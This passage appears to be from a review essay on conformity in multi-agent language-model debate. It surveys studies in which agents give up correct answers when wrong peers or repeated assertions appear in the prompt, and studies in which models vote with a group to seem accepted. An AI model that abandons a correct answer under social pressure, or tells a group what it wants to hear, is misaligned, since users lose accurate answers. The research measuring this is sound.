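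The ratings are weak support for that conclusion because DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct solution and told to score agents partly by it. An agent that called another's correct reasoning wrong was supposed to get a 2. The top score for agreeing required the agent to behave correctly as well as argue soundly. Scores that depend on the right answer will tend to predict right answers, even if the quality of the argument influenced no one. The scores did not depend entirely on correctness, since an agent could get a 3 for spotting a real error and then agreeing with another wrong answer. Wu and colleagues do not report comparing the ratings with human ones.

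When GPT-5-mini supplied a highly rated argument on an eight-player puzzle, its teammates ended correct 80% of the time, compared with 93% when the weaker GPT-4.1-mini supplied one. This gap may be due more to the teammates than to the model making the argument. GPT-5-mini argued with Qwen-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while GPT-4.1-mini argued with Qwen-Flash and the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wu and colleagues likewise suggest that weak models are poor at telling good arguments from bad.

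*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) provides more evidence of that weakness. It used people and models as judges of debates. Debate made the human judges more accurate and corrected far more of their beliefs than it reversed. But in panels of copies of one model, wrong positions appeared at least as persuasive as correct ones.

### Does a more capable model resist better?

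The stronger models escaped a wrong majority on the puzzles about a third of the time, and the weakest almost never did. Capability seems to help, but the term covers size, knowledge and the ability to reason through a particular question, which do not protect a model equally against a wrong majority.

Among Hussain and Nielbo's models, four peers with the same wrong answer overturned 22.8% of correct MMLU answers on average, with a range from 1.8% to 83.7%. More accurate models gave up a smaller share of their correct answers (a correlation of −0.64), but the number of parameters active at each step had almost no correlation with that share (0.01). Some of a weak model's correct answers are lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn, so Hussain and Nielbo repeated the analysis with only the answers that a model had kept when a single peer gave a wrong answer. The correlation with accuracy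 was nearly the same, at −0.62.

Accuracy and yielding were far more strongly related across subjects than across models. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, average accuracy and yielding had a correlation of −0.92. On SimpleQA, which asks for isolated facts such as dates, accurate models were hardly more resistant than others, and a unanimous wrong group overturned 71.0% of correct answers. A model that can derive an answer can use the derivation to check what its peers say, which it can't do when it only recalls a date. Logic puzzles therefore make it easier for capable models to resist a wrong majority.

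Reasoning before answering helps for the same reason. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it in 13.3% of trials when they answered immediately and in 6.7% when they reasoned first. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) placed OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, among GPT-4o agents that argued for wrong answers. o4-mini's performance still dropped sharply once those agents formed a majority.

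In all three of these experiments, the researchers controlled the peers' answers. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) instead ran live debates among three copies of one model on MMLU-Pro and counted how often a correct majority became a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B changed their answers at nearly the same rate, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Sonnet lost 2.2%. Across seven model families, those with more accurate initial votes generally lost fewer correct majorities.

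Weaker models also had more to gain from debate. In 6,525 debates among open models, 804 wrong majorities became right and 251 right ones became wrong, so debate raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 8.5 percentage points. More reasoning reduced both kinds of change. When Li, Liu and Yuen raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to medium, the share of right majorities that became wrong fell from 3.1% to 2.2%, and the share of wrong majorities that became right fell from 16.0% to 12.2%.

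These figures concern majorities that began right or were corrected, and do not measure how well a lone correct agent holds out. A search in October 2026 found no debate experiment that measures this for that year's flagship models on questions with checkable answers. The nearest results come from smaller models. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each lost one correct majority in 200 of Li, Liu and Yuen's debates, too few cases to estimate a rate precisely.

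Two experiments did include larger recent models, but on questions without a correct answer. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) put models into four-agent discussions of moral questions. GPT-5.4 maintained its position against two opponents as long as it had one ally, but yielded when all three peers opposed it. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did not yield even then. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), groups of agents had to settle on a shared label. When the models differed greatly in size, the larger one's label won in 67% of trials with GPT-5 models and 81% with Claude 5 models. A capable model may therefore be the agent the others follow, including when it is wrong, rather than a dissenter that needs protection.

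## Answer changes with and without peers

The mixed-team and logic-puzzle experiments had no control without peers, so they don't show how many answer changes the peers caused. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) added such a control to a debate among five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

### Three second answers from one starting point

The agents first answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro independently. They were unanimous on 3,860 of them and disagreed on 1,040. On each of the 1,040, every agent then answered again in three separate conditions, starting from its round 0 answer each time:

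- With no peers, the prompt repeated the question and the agent's previous answer and asked it to reconsider.
- With answers only, the prompt also listed the other four agents' answers.
- With answers and reasoning, it added the reasoning behind each of those answers.

The prompts were otherwise the same, and none mentioned a majority or how reliable the peers were. Five agents and 1,040 questions give 5,200 agent-question pairs, each with three versions of the second answer to compare.

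Five copies of one model disagreed even though they received identical prompts at temperature 0. That setting is meant to remove randomness, but some remains in practice. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that the smaller GPT-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs with the same prompt at temperature 0. A small difference early in the reasoning can lead to a different answer when the model is nearly undecided.

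GPT-4o therefore answers most of the 1,040 questions inconsistently, so many answers should change on a second attempt. An agent that picks one option 60% of the time and another 40%, regardless of its earlier choice, will change its answer in 48% of cases.

### How much changes without peers

The agents changed their answer in 1,923 of the 5,200 pairs (36.98%) with no peers, and in 46.85% when they saw their peers' answers. Without the no-peer control, researchers would have attributed all of the changes made with peers to the debate.

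Hao and colleagues use a narrower measure, strict conformity. An agent conforms in this sense if it keeps its answer when asked again alone but adopts a peer's answer when it sees the peers' answers. Of the 3,277 pairs that were stable without peers, 960 (29.3%) met this definition. The 5,200 pairs divide as follows:

| What the agent did | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer with no peers | 1,923 | 37.0% |
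| Kept it alone, but adopted a peer's answer on seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Adopted a peer's answer only when it also saw the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Kept its answer throughout | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Other | 143 | 2.8% |

The no-peer control greatly reduces the apparent amount of conformity. Agents adopted an answer they had seen from a peer in 2,141 pairs, but in more than half of these (1,181), the agent also changed its answer without peers. Agents gave up a correct answer for a peer's wrong one in 501 pairs, but only 295 of those agents kept the correct answer when working alone. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a judging panel, where most changes of verdict also occurred without peers, but peers determined the direction of the change.

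The strict conformity measure includes agents that adopt an answer only one peer holds, so some of the 295 agents may have left a correct majority. Hao and colleagues nevertheless call all 295 cases harmful conformity. The definition of that term given earlier is narrower and covers only correct minorities facing a wrong majority.

One answer without peers is also a noisy test of stability. An agent with a 20% chance of changing its answer when asked again will pass the test 80% of the time, then have the same 20% chance of changing in the next condition, whatever its peers answer. Some of the 960 adoptions may therefore be due to chance. On the other hand, the measure leaves out any influence that peers had on the 1,923 unstable pairs. Asking each agent several times without peers would reduce both errors.

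### Corrections and new errors

In 349 of the 960 adoptions, a wrong agent adopted the correct answer. In 295, a correct agent adopted a wrong answer, and in 316, an agent exchanged one wrong answer for another.

The first version of the paper described 611 of the 960 adoptions (63.6%) as changes from correct to wrong. That count mistakenly included 316 changes from one wrong answer to another. Only 295 adoptions (30.7%) replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

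Of the 3,277 stable pairs, 1,466 began with a correct answer and 1,811 with a wrong one, which gives these rates:

| Round 0 answer | Stable pairs | Adopted the correct answer | Adopted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,466 | does not apply | 295 (20.1%) |
| Wrong | 1,811 | 349 (19.3%) | 316 (17.4%) |

Correct agents adopted wrong answers about as often as wrong agents adopted correct ones. At face value, this means the agents could not tell correct answers from wrong ones.

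However, the comparison is biased against beneficial changes. On these questions, a correct agent always has at least one wrong peer, because the agents disagree and only one answer is right. A wrong agent may have no correct peer, since all five agents can disagree and still be wrong. Such an agent can't adopt a correct answer from a peer, but it still counts in the denominator of the beneficial rate. If just 77 of the 1,811 wrong agents had no correct peer, excluding them would raise the beneficial rate above the harmful rate.

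The number of peers who hold an answer matters too. Suppose agents adopt an answer 10% of the time when one peer holds it and 40% of the time when three do, whether or not it is right. Suppose also that of 100 correct agents, 80 face a wrong answer held by one peer and 20 face one held by three, while of 100 wrong agents, 20 face the correct answer held by one peer and 80 face it held by three. The correct agents will then adopt a wrong answer 16% of the time, and the wrong agents will adopt the correct answer 34% of the time. This difference comes entirely from the number of supporters, so a fair comparison is between agents that face the same number.

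Hao and colleagues therefore looked at cases where at least one peer had the correct answer, and adjusted for peer support. After the adjustment, beneficial adoption exceeded harmful adoption for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro. The agents favoured correct answers to some extent, which the raw counts had not shown.

The agents saw only their peers' answers, so better arguments from the correct peers cannot explain this result. Seeing the correct option may have led an agent to check it, and a correct option is more likely to pass a check. Agents may also hold wrong answers less firmly, which a single attempt without peers doesn't detect.

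Despite this preference for correct answers, most agents that were alone in answering correctly adopted a wrong answer. Hao and colleagues report rates of 68.4% and 95.9% for two sets of such agents.

### Unanimous peers who are all right or all wrong

Experiments with scripted peer answers can give correct and wrong answers equal support. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) did this with four small open models and 2,500 questions from seven datasets. Each model answered alone, then saw short statements from six simulated peers, such as "I think this answer is (B)", and answered again. The peers were all correct, all wrong with the same answer, or mixed.

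Their conclusion is the opposite of the adjusted result for GPT-4o. Compared with mixed peers, unanimous wrong peers raised the share of correct answers that became wrong by 47.3 points, from 15.6% to 62.9%. Unanimous correct peers raised the share of wrong answers that became correct by 18.8 points, from 32.7% to 51.5%.

The choice of baseline accounts for part of that gap. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the correct answer already had the most support. This would tend to raise the rate of correction and lower the rate of new errors before either group became unanimous. Comparing only the unanimous conditions leaves a gap of 11.4 points, and it varies by model:

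| Model | Correct answers that became wrong, all peers wrong | Wrong answers that became correct, all peers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% |

Qwen followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. The other three models were easier to mislead than to correct. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder, which would limit how much any peer can help.

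Some of these models also changed their answers often when no peer gave an answer. When all six peers said only that they were unsure, Mistral and Llama changed about 44% of their answers, compared with 7.4% for Qwen and 9.1% for Gemma. The 61.3% for Mistral therefore probably includes many changes that the peers' wrong answers did not cause.

### One correct peer among four

Hao and colleagues also constructed the peers' answers, varying how many of the four peers were correct:

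| Correct peers | Accuracy of the second answer | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% | 0.06 to 1 |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% | 0.16 to 1 |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% | 8.3 to 1 |

A single correct agent added only 8.4 points. A second added 47.2, even though the correct answer still had no majority. One correct agent may therefore be of almost no help to the agents around it, but a second can decide the outcome.

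Under Estornell and Liu's lemma, if all responses carry equal weight, each replacement of a wrong peer with a correct one should multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Here the factor was 2.7 for the first replacement, 9.7 for the second and 5.2 for the third. It was largest when the wrong answers lost their majority, which suggests that agents may respond to which side is ahead as well as to the number on each side. But these figures are averages over many questions, and averaging can distort the factors even if the lemma holds for each question.

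The same numerical split can have a much weaker effect. In another test, GPT-4o first answered correctly, then saw three peers with the same wrong answer and one with the correct answer. It kept its correct answer in 94.95% of 14,055 cases and adopted the majority's answer in 4.05%. The test used only questions that both GPT-4o and a second model, Qwen3-Plus, had answered correctly before, so many of the questions were probably easy. The rate at which agents yield to a three-to-one majority can't be interpreted without considering the questions used to measure it.

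### More correct agents and the same vote

Individual GPT-4o agents were more accurate after reading their peers' reasoning than after being re-asked without it, but the majority vote was not. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 77.35% of the time both after re-asking without peers and after full debate.

Debate and re-asking each got 107 questions right that the other got wrong, so their overall accuracy was the same. If the questions are independent, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 0.6 percentage points across the full set, or 2.8 points on the 1,040 questions that the agents debated. Either procedure could still have a modest advantage on the debated questions.

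Three invented questions show how individual gains can disappear in the vote:

| Question | Correct agents after re-asking | Correct agents after debate | Change in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | none |
| B | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | wrong to right |
| C | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | right to wrong |

Debate produces ten correct individual answers here and re-asking produces eight, but with either method the majority vote is correct on two of the three questions. The two extra correct answers were both on question A, where the majority would have been correct without them.

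Full debate also used 57% more tokens than re-asking, with no measurable benefit in this experiment for a developer who needs only the majority's answer.

Smaller models did worse. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran three rounds with teams of ten copies of one model with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and less common numbers, and difficult science, mathematics and accounting questions from MMLU. They added a second control, in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether the extra text alone affects the answers. The table shows the accuracy of the final vote.

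| Questions and model | No peers | Unrelated reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

Debate scored lower than re-asking in all six comparisons, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Debate also used more than twice as many tokens each time, and up to 3.4 times as many.

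A single Qwen agent answering once scored 25.6% on GSM-Hard. Debate scored 33 points higher, but the control, which used repeated attempts and a vote without any exchange between agents, scored slightly higher still.

On GSM-Hard, Ministral scored 17.0 points lower when it read reasoning about other problems than when it worked alone, and another 10.6 points lower when it read its peers' work on the same problem. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from handling a longer prompt. The limit of 350 tokens per answer may also have contributed. Bertalanič and Fortuna raised it to 1,024 for the MMLU questions because many answers in a pilot, especially Ministral's, had failed to follow the required format, but they kept the lower limit for GSM-Hard.

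They also found that individual Qwen agents on GSM-Hard corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers after reading their peers' answers and abandoned 6.9% of their correct ones. The vote still scored below the no-peer control, and they think the voting step discarded the individual gains. That may be part of the explanation, but agents working alone may have corrected more of their wrong answers or abandoned fewer of their correct ones, in which case there was no gain over the control to discard.

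### Telling agents not to follow

If developers could predict harmful adoptions, they could intervene only where a correct answer was at risk. Hao and colleagues tried to predict which of the 1,466 stable, correct agents would adopt a wrong answer. They used four measures of the peers' answers, such as how many peers agreed with the agent and how many shared the most common wrong answer. With these measures, they ranked an agent that yielded as more at risk than one that did not about 79% of the time. With three measures of the agent's confidence and the length of its reasoning, they did so 48% of the time, which is no better than chance.

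The confidence that agents stated was especially uninformative. On a scale from 0 to 100, they averaged 99.5 when right and 97.2 when wrong.

The intervention was a paragraph in the prompt that told the agent to re-evaluate the question independently and to change its answer only if it could name a concrete reason why its first answer was wrong, not merely because others had chosen differently. Among the 294 agents most at risk, the share that gave up the correct answer for a wrong one fell from 52.7% to 39.1%, and accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.1%.

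This test favoured the intervention because every agent had started with the correct answer. Any instruction that made agents change their answers less often would have raised their accuracy. Selecting these agents also required the answer key, which nobody has when using debate on a new question.

Hao and colleagues then selected agents without the answer key, choosing the fifth of all 5,200 pairs in which the agent seemed most likely to adopt any peer's answer. Only 19.4% of these agents had started out right. The first version of the paper gives the effects of the same instruction on this group:

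| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adopted a peer's answer | −9.0 |
| Adopted a wrong peer answer | −6.9 |
| Adopted the correct answer from a peer | −2.1 |
| Accuracy | −0.8 |

The instruction made agents less likely to follow their peers but did not improve accuracy, which fell slightly, within the margin of error. Avoiding a wrong peer answer helps only if the agent already has the correct one, and about four fifths of these agents did not. The instruction mostly stopped agents from switching from one wrong answer to another, which does not affect accuracy, but it also prevented some corrections.

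Qu and colleagues found a similar result when they asked models to reflect on the conversation before giving a final answer. The models became less willing to change their answers, including when changing would have corrected a mistake.

### Differences between models

How often a model changes its answer alone varies widely. In the first version of their paper, Hao and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models on the same 4,900 questions:

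| Model | Questions with disagreement | Answers changed with no peers | Strict conformity among stable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,040 | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 | 11.9% | 21.9% |
| Qwen-Plus | 337 | 74.1% | 38.7% |

Each row covers only the questions on which copies of that model disagreed, so the models faced different questions. Qwen-Plus changed its answer less often when it saw its peers' answers (47.8%) than when it saw none (74.1%). Peers seem to have made the model less likely to change its answer overall, but comparing its answers only before and after the exchange would make them look like the cause of many changes.

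The models also reacted differently to what a peer wrote. In 500 constructed cases, one peer gave a wrong answer in one of three forms. It was a bare assertion, an assertion with empty reasoning, or an assertion with a plausible but mistaken argument about the question. The empty reasoning consisted of general remarks, for example that the option "fits the overall context of the question". (A bare assertion still has a speaker, which *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) removes while leaving the answer in place.)

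Adding empty reasoning to the assertion raised GPT-4o's adoption of the wrong answer by 13.4 points, lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 12.0 and barely changed Qwen3-Plus's, which fell by 1.4. Replacing the empty reasoning with a specific but mistaken argument increased adoption in all three models, by 8.8 points for GPT-4o, 25.4 for DeepSeek and 18.0 for Qwen. The texts also differed in length, so the content of the argument may not explain the whole increase.

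## The same wrong answer repeated with no speaker

The no-peer control in Hao and colleagues' experiment removed both the peers and their answers, so it can't show whether an agent that switched was responding to the peers or just to the answer in the prompt.

Hu and Qu (2026) argue in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* that earlier conformity tests share a confound, because a prompt that reports peers' answers both names speakers and repeats an answer. When they removed the speakers but kept the repeated answer, models still changed two thirds of their correct answers.

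*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted Asch's experiment to text. A model answered a question it could answer correctly alone, after up to nine other participants in a dialogue had all given the same wrong answer. Llama-3-8B gave up more correct answers as the group grew, but its accuracy hardly fell when the participants gave wrong answers picked at random. This rules out the dialogue format as the cause. It doesn't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of repetition, because a unanimous group also repeats one answer more often than a divided group does.

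*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 reasoning questions with six scripted peers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the largest models from five families lost an average of 23.5% of their correct answers, ranging from 10.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 39.7% for Gemma 2 27B. Here too, the six copies of the answer always came from six speakers, so the results can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the number of speakers.

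### Two answers with six lines in between

Hu and Qu tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on the 2,500 multiple-choice questions that Qu and colleagues had used with scripted peers. The test has three steps:

1. The model reads the question and its options. Hu and Qu record the probability it gives to each option letter and take the most probable one as its answer.
2. They add this answer to the prompt, followed by six lines that all assert the same wrong option. They pick the wrong option that the model rated most probable.
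3. The model answers the same question again.

Taking the most probable letter removes the randomness of sampling, so any change must come from the added text or from the second request. Every condition starts from the same first answers by the six models, 6,860 of which (about 46%) were right.

In the version with no source, each of the six lines reads "The answer is B", and the sentence before them mentions no person or group. The other versions attribute the answer to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on, to named peers who speak conversationally ("Alice: I'm fairly sure the answer is B"), or to a panel of expert professors. Hu and Qu also ran each version with the correct option in all six lines.

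| Text between the two answers | Correct answers lost when the lines were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when the lines were right |
|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check, no lines | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| No source | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| Numbered persons | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Named peers | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Expert panel | 79.4% | 78.4% |

(The first two rows assert no answer, so they serve as baselines for both columns.)

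Six unattributed lines repeating the same wrong answer lowered the models' scores by 56 points more than a plain request to double-check, and by 47 points more than six lines of neutral filler. Attributing the answer to numbered persons made the drop 9 points smaller, and attributing it to experts made it 13 points larger. Most of the expert effect came from the sentence introducing the panel. On questions where the model had been less than 90% sure, the word "Expert" alone added 1.9 points to the drop, and the introduction added another 8.8.

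The averages conceal disagreement between the models about ordinary speakers:

| Model | No source | Numbered persons | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.0% | 48.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6% | 77.8% | 98.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.1% | 51.2% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.1% | 42.6% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.3% | 61.3% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 60.9% | 95.4% |

Numbered persons made Gemma and Llama lose more correct answers and made the other four lose fewer.

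Hu and Qu treat the 66.5% as a baseline that exists without any speaker, and attribute only the increase above it to speakers. This subtraction assumes the same process operates in both conditions. The model might change its answer after a bare line because it treats the line as a hint from the user, but after a line from Person 1 because it defers to a group. If either cause is enough to change an answer, the size of one effect is a poor guide to the size of the other. Subtraction would also give numbered persons an influence of minus 9 points, which is hard to interpret as a measure of social pressure. The experiment does show that a high rate of yielding to peers isn't, on its own, evidence that the peers mattered.

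### Controls on the wording

To check whether the models were reacting to any text that looked like an answer, Hu and Qu had the six lines assert an option that did not exist, such as E on a question with options A to D. The models then lost 15.2% of their correct answers, fewer than with the neutral reminders. This is partly because the scoring considers only the options that exist, so a model could never count as having chosen E. The control still shows that six lines that look like answers do not make the models spread their choices among the remaining options.

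Exact wording made little difference. The loss was 65.9% when each of the six lines phrased the assertion differently. It was 60.7% when the lines asserted a random wrong option, so the effect does not depend on choosing the model's most likely mistake.

A test in which Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B wrote their own answers, without options to choose from, is less convincing than it first appears. The models gave up 75.4% of their correct answers after seeing the bare lines, but they gave up about 49% when simply asked to double-check. The lines therefore added 26.5 points, less than half of what they added in the main experiment.

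### When the repeated answer is correct

In every version, the models adopted a correct assertion about as often as they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. When the lines named no source, the models corrected 63.1% of their wrong answers and abandoned 66.5% of their right ones. The models show little sign of checking the assertion against the question, although the questions they first got wrong are probably harder, as in Qu and colleagues' comparison.

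Models sometimes change their answers for reasons other than following the repeated lines. When models had answered correctly and then read six times that their answer was correct, they still abandoned it 25.7% of the time. They may take being asked again as a sign that something was wrong with their first answer, or the repeated text may disrupt them. Changing only the letter in the lines accounts for about 41 of the 66.5 points.

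### One line against several speakers

In a separate test, Hu and Qu varied the number of lines shown to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on two of the question sets. They compared copies of one unattributed line with lines from the same number of differently named speakers.

| Share of correct answers lost | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one unattributed line | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
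| A different named speaker for each line | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

A single line giving the wrong answer with no speaker displaced more correct answers than six speakers did. Repetition cannot explain this, since the line appeared only once and each further copy weakened the effect. Hu and Qu suggest that one line works as a concise cue, while many identical lines begin to look like a disturbance in the prompt.

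They also propose, as a working hypothesis, that models add up repeated assertions as if each were independent evidence. Estornell and Liu's lemma likewise implies that every extra copy should push the agent further toward the wrong answer. The figures for the repeated line are evidence against both. The results for distinct speakers fit a little better, because the loss rose between one speaker and three, but it fell again with six.

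Zhu and colleagues had found some evidence that repetition does matter. When they replaced a list of identical answers with one sentence saying that all the earlier participants had chosen B, models followed the majority less often, even though the majority was just as large. The two experiments' results may differ because Zhu and colleagues kept a speaker, an "organiser" who reported the group's choice. Layout also has large effects. With six bare lines, the same two models lost 74.7% of their correct answers in the test above and 97.0% in another test on the same question sets. Hu and Qu caution against comparing absolute rates across their tests.

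This means that when a debating agent reads five similar answers and switches to a wrong one, the number of answers may matter less than it seems to, because one alone might have changed its answer. The switch doesn't show that the agent counted its peers and deferred to the larger side, only that a wrong answer was in the prompt. Pruning similar answers, as Estornell and Liu propose, may also fall short, because a single remaining statement of the wrong answer could be enough to mislead models like these.

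### Where the speaker does matter

Other experiments keep the answer the same and change only who gives it. Soffer and colleagues told each model that it belonged to "Group Blue" and showed it seven peers with the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer in 16.4% of trials when the peers were also in Group Blue, and in 4.2% when they were in Group Green. The colours were arbitrary and the answers identical, so the label alone made the models about four times as likely to adopt the wrong answer. When the models reasoned before answering, the gap narrowed, with rates of 8.0% and 4.8%.

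Soffer and colleagues found a rate of 13.3% with peers that had no group label, far below the 57.4% that Hu and Qu found with numbered persons. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, and Soffer and colleagues counted only changes to the peers' answer. Neither figure therefore measures how conformist language models are in general.

BenchForm shows another kind of speaker effect. Weng and colleagues had the six peers answer several earlier questions wrongly and then answer the last one correctly. The five large models lost 47.2% of their correct answers on that last question, twice as many as when the peers simply gave a wrong answer. A tendency to copy repeated text would have kept the models right, because every peer gave the correct answer. The models seem to have learned from the earlier questions to distrust these peers, or to expect the right answer to differ from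 theirs.

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, studied choices with no correct answer, such as whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. In psychology, normative conformity means going along with a group to gain acceptance or avoid conflict, and informational conformity means following it because it may be right. Four of six models voted with their peers more often when the ballot was public than when it was anonymous. A fifth, GPT-5.1, did so once the researchers added to the prompt that the vote would affect later evaluations. The peers' opinions were the same in each case, so informational conformity can't easily explain the difference. The models may still have been acting out what a person would do in the scenario, without having any stake in being accepted themselves.

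Repeating an answer can therefore sway a model even when the answer isn't attributed to anyone, and attributing it to a speaker can change how much it sways the model. Standard debates on factual questions don't mention a public ballot or later evaluations, and they usually label the agents only by number, which is closest to Hu and Qu's numbered persons.

### How far the result carries over to debate

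Hu and Qu took each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, before the model could write any reasoning. Debating agents normally reason first, which seems to matter a great deal. When Qu and colleagues asked four of the same models to think step by step, the share of correct answers they gave up when faced with six wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 36.5%. The models also became less likely to accept corrections, perhaps because their own written reasoning stayed in the prompt and they kept following it. Neither experiment tested unattributed lines on models that reason first, so the speaker-free baseline in an ordinary debate could be much lower than 66.5%.

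The agent's own earlier response was also unusually short, with only a letter and a confidence rating, so the model had no argument to return to. The inserted lines contained no arguments either. In a debate, a peer's argument can expose the peer's mistake or, as in Hao and colleagues' tests, make the wrong answer more convincing.

Correct agents sometimes have support from others. When three of the six lines supported the right answer and three the wrong one, models lost 44.3% of their correct answers if the lines had no source and 36.5% if they were attributed to numbered persons. Both rates are far above the 10.3% lost after a plain request to double-check.

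The effect of model size is unclear. In Hu and Qu's experiment, the loss with no source rose from 62.1% for the smallest Qwen model to 91.8% for the largest, but even the largest had only 7 billion parameters. In BenchForm, which covered a wider range of sizes, larger models did better. With six wrong peers, Qwen2-7B lost 95.3% of its correct answers and Qwen2-72B lost 28.9%.

The closest evidence for current models comes from Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. They asked six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to fill the blank in ten sentences, and repeated each question 100 times. Then they told the models that up to ten other participants had all chosen a particular word. With ten participants, a model chose that word 49 percentage points more often if it had sometimes written the word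 without being told about the others. The increase was 30 points if the model had never written the word but it was close in meaning to the model's favourite. Words far in meaning showed no increase. Going from five participants to ten changed the averages by less than 3 points.

Current models still move toward answers they already find plausible, and increasing the group size beyond five has little effect. Every condition in the experiment had speakers, and several words could fit each blank, so the experiment doesn't show how often these models would give up a correct answer because of a line with no speaker.

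### Treating an assertion as evidence

A model that follows an unattributed statement may be behaving sensibly, because most text in a prompt is there to help with the task, and a statement of the answer is often true. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat the repeated answer as evidence and weigh it differently depending on its source. Hussain and Nielbo similarly view peer pressure as a form of the conflict that arises when a document in the prompt contradicts what the model knows.

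Hu and Qu's figures give a rough estimate of when following the lines raises accuracy. The models began with 46% of their answers correct. At the rates measured with no source, they would finish with about 68% correct if the lines were always right and about 19% if they were always wrong. Following the lines would raise accuracy if they were right more than about 54% of the time, assuming they were equally reliable on easy and hard questions. A reference book would easily meet that standard, but a single copy of the same model, right 46% of the time, would not. A majority of copies would usually do better than a single copy, but not on questions where they share a mistake, which is where a correct minority needs to resist.

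Hu and Qu also tested whether the models would discount a worthless source. They used the same two models and question sets as in the comparison of speakers, but attributed six identical assertions to different origins. The models lost 98.9% of their correct answers when the lines were attributed to "a retrieved reference" and 91.5% when they were attributed to "a person". The models gave less weight to the lines when the prompt called them an unrelated random string, but still lost 52.0% of their correct answers.

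## Whether an agent that yields has changed its mind

The experiments so far counted changes in what agents wrote. An agent that drops a correct answer after reading its peers' answers may have been persuaded, or it may be repeating their answer while still working out its own. The transcript looks the same in both cases, but the difference matters because agreement among five agents is better evidence for an answer if all five found it convincing than if two merely went along.

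### Asking in private

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, compared what agents said in a group with what they said in private. They gave five GPT-3.5-Turbo agents different nationalities and had them debate survey questions about international relations. Each agent gave its opinion alone before the debate and again in a private interview afterwards. They counted an agent as conforming if it voiced its teammates' opinion during the debate but gave a different one in both private answers.

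When one agent initially disagreed with four others that shared an opinion, it gave its original opinion in the interview 46.5% of the time. These agents had voiced a different opinion during the debate 43% of the time on average, so some of them went along with the majority in the debate and returned to their original opinion in the interview.

But the private answers were unstable even without disagreement. In groups that began unanimous, 29% of agents gave a different opinion in the interview. Across all the debates, 15.6% of interview answers matched neither the agent's first opinion nor anything an agent had said. Baltaji and colleagues had no control in which agents answered twice without a debate, so chance may explain some of the reversals. A private answer is also a response to a prompt, and may be no closer to what the model computes than the public one.

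### A fact that nobody states

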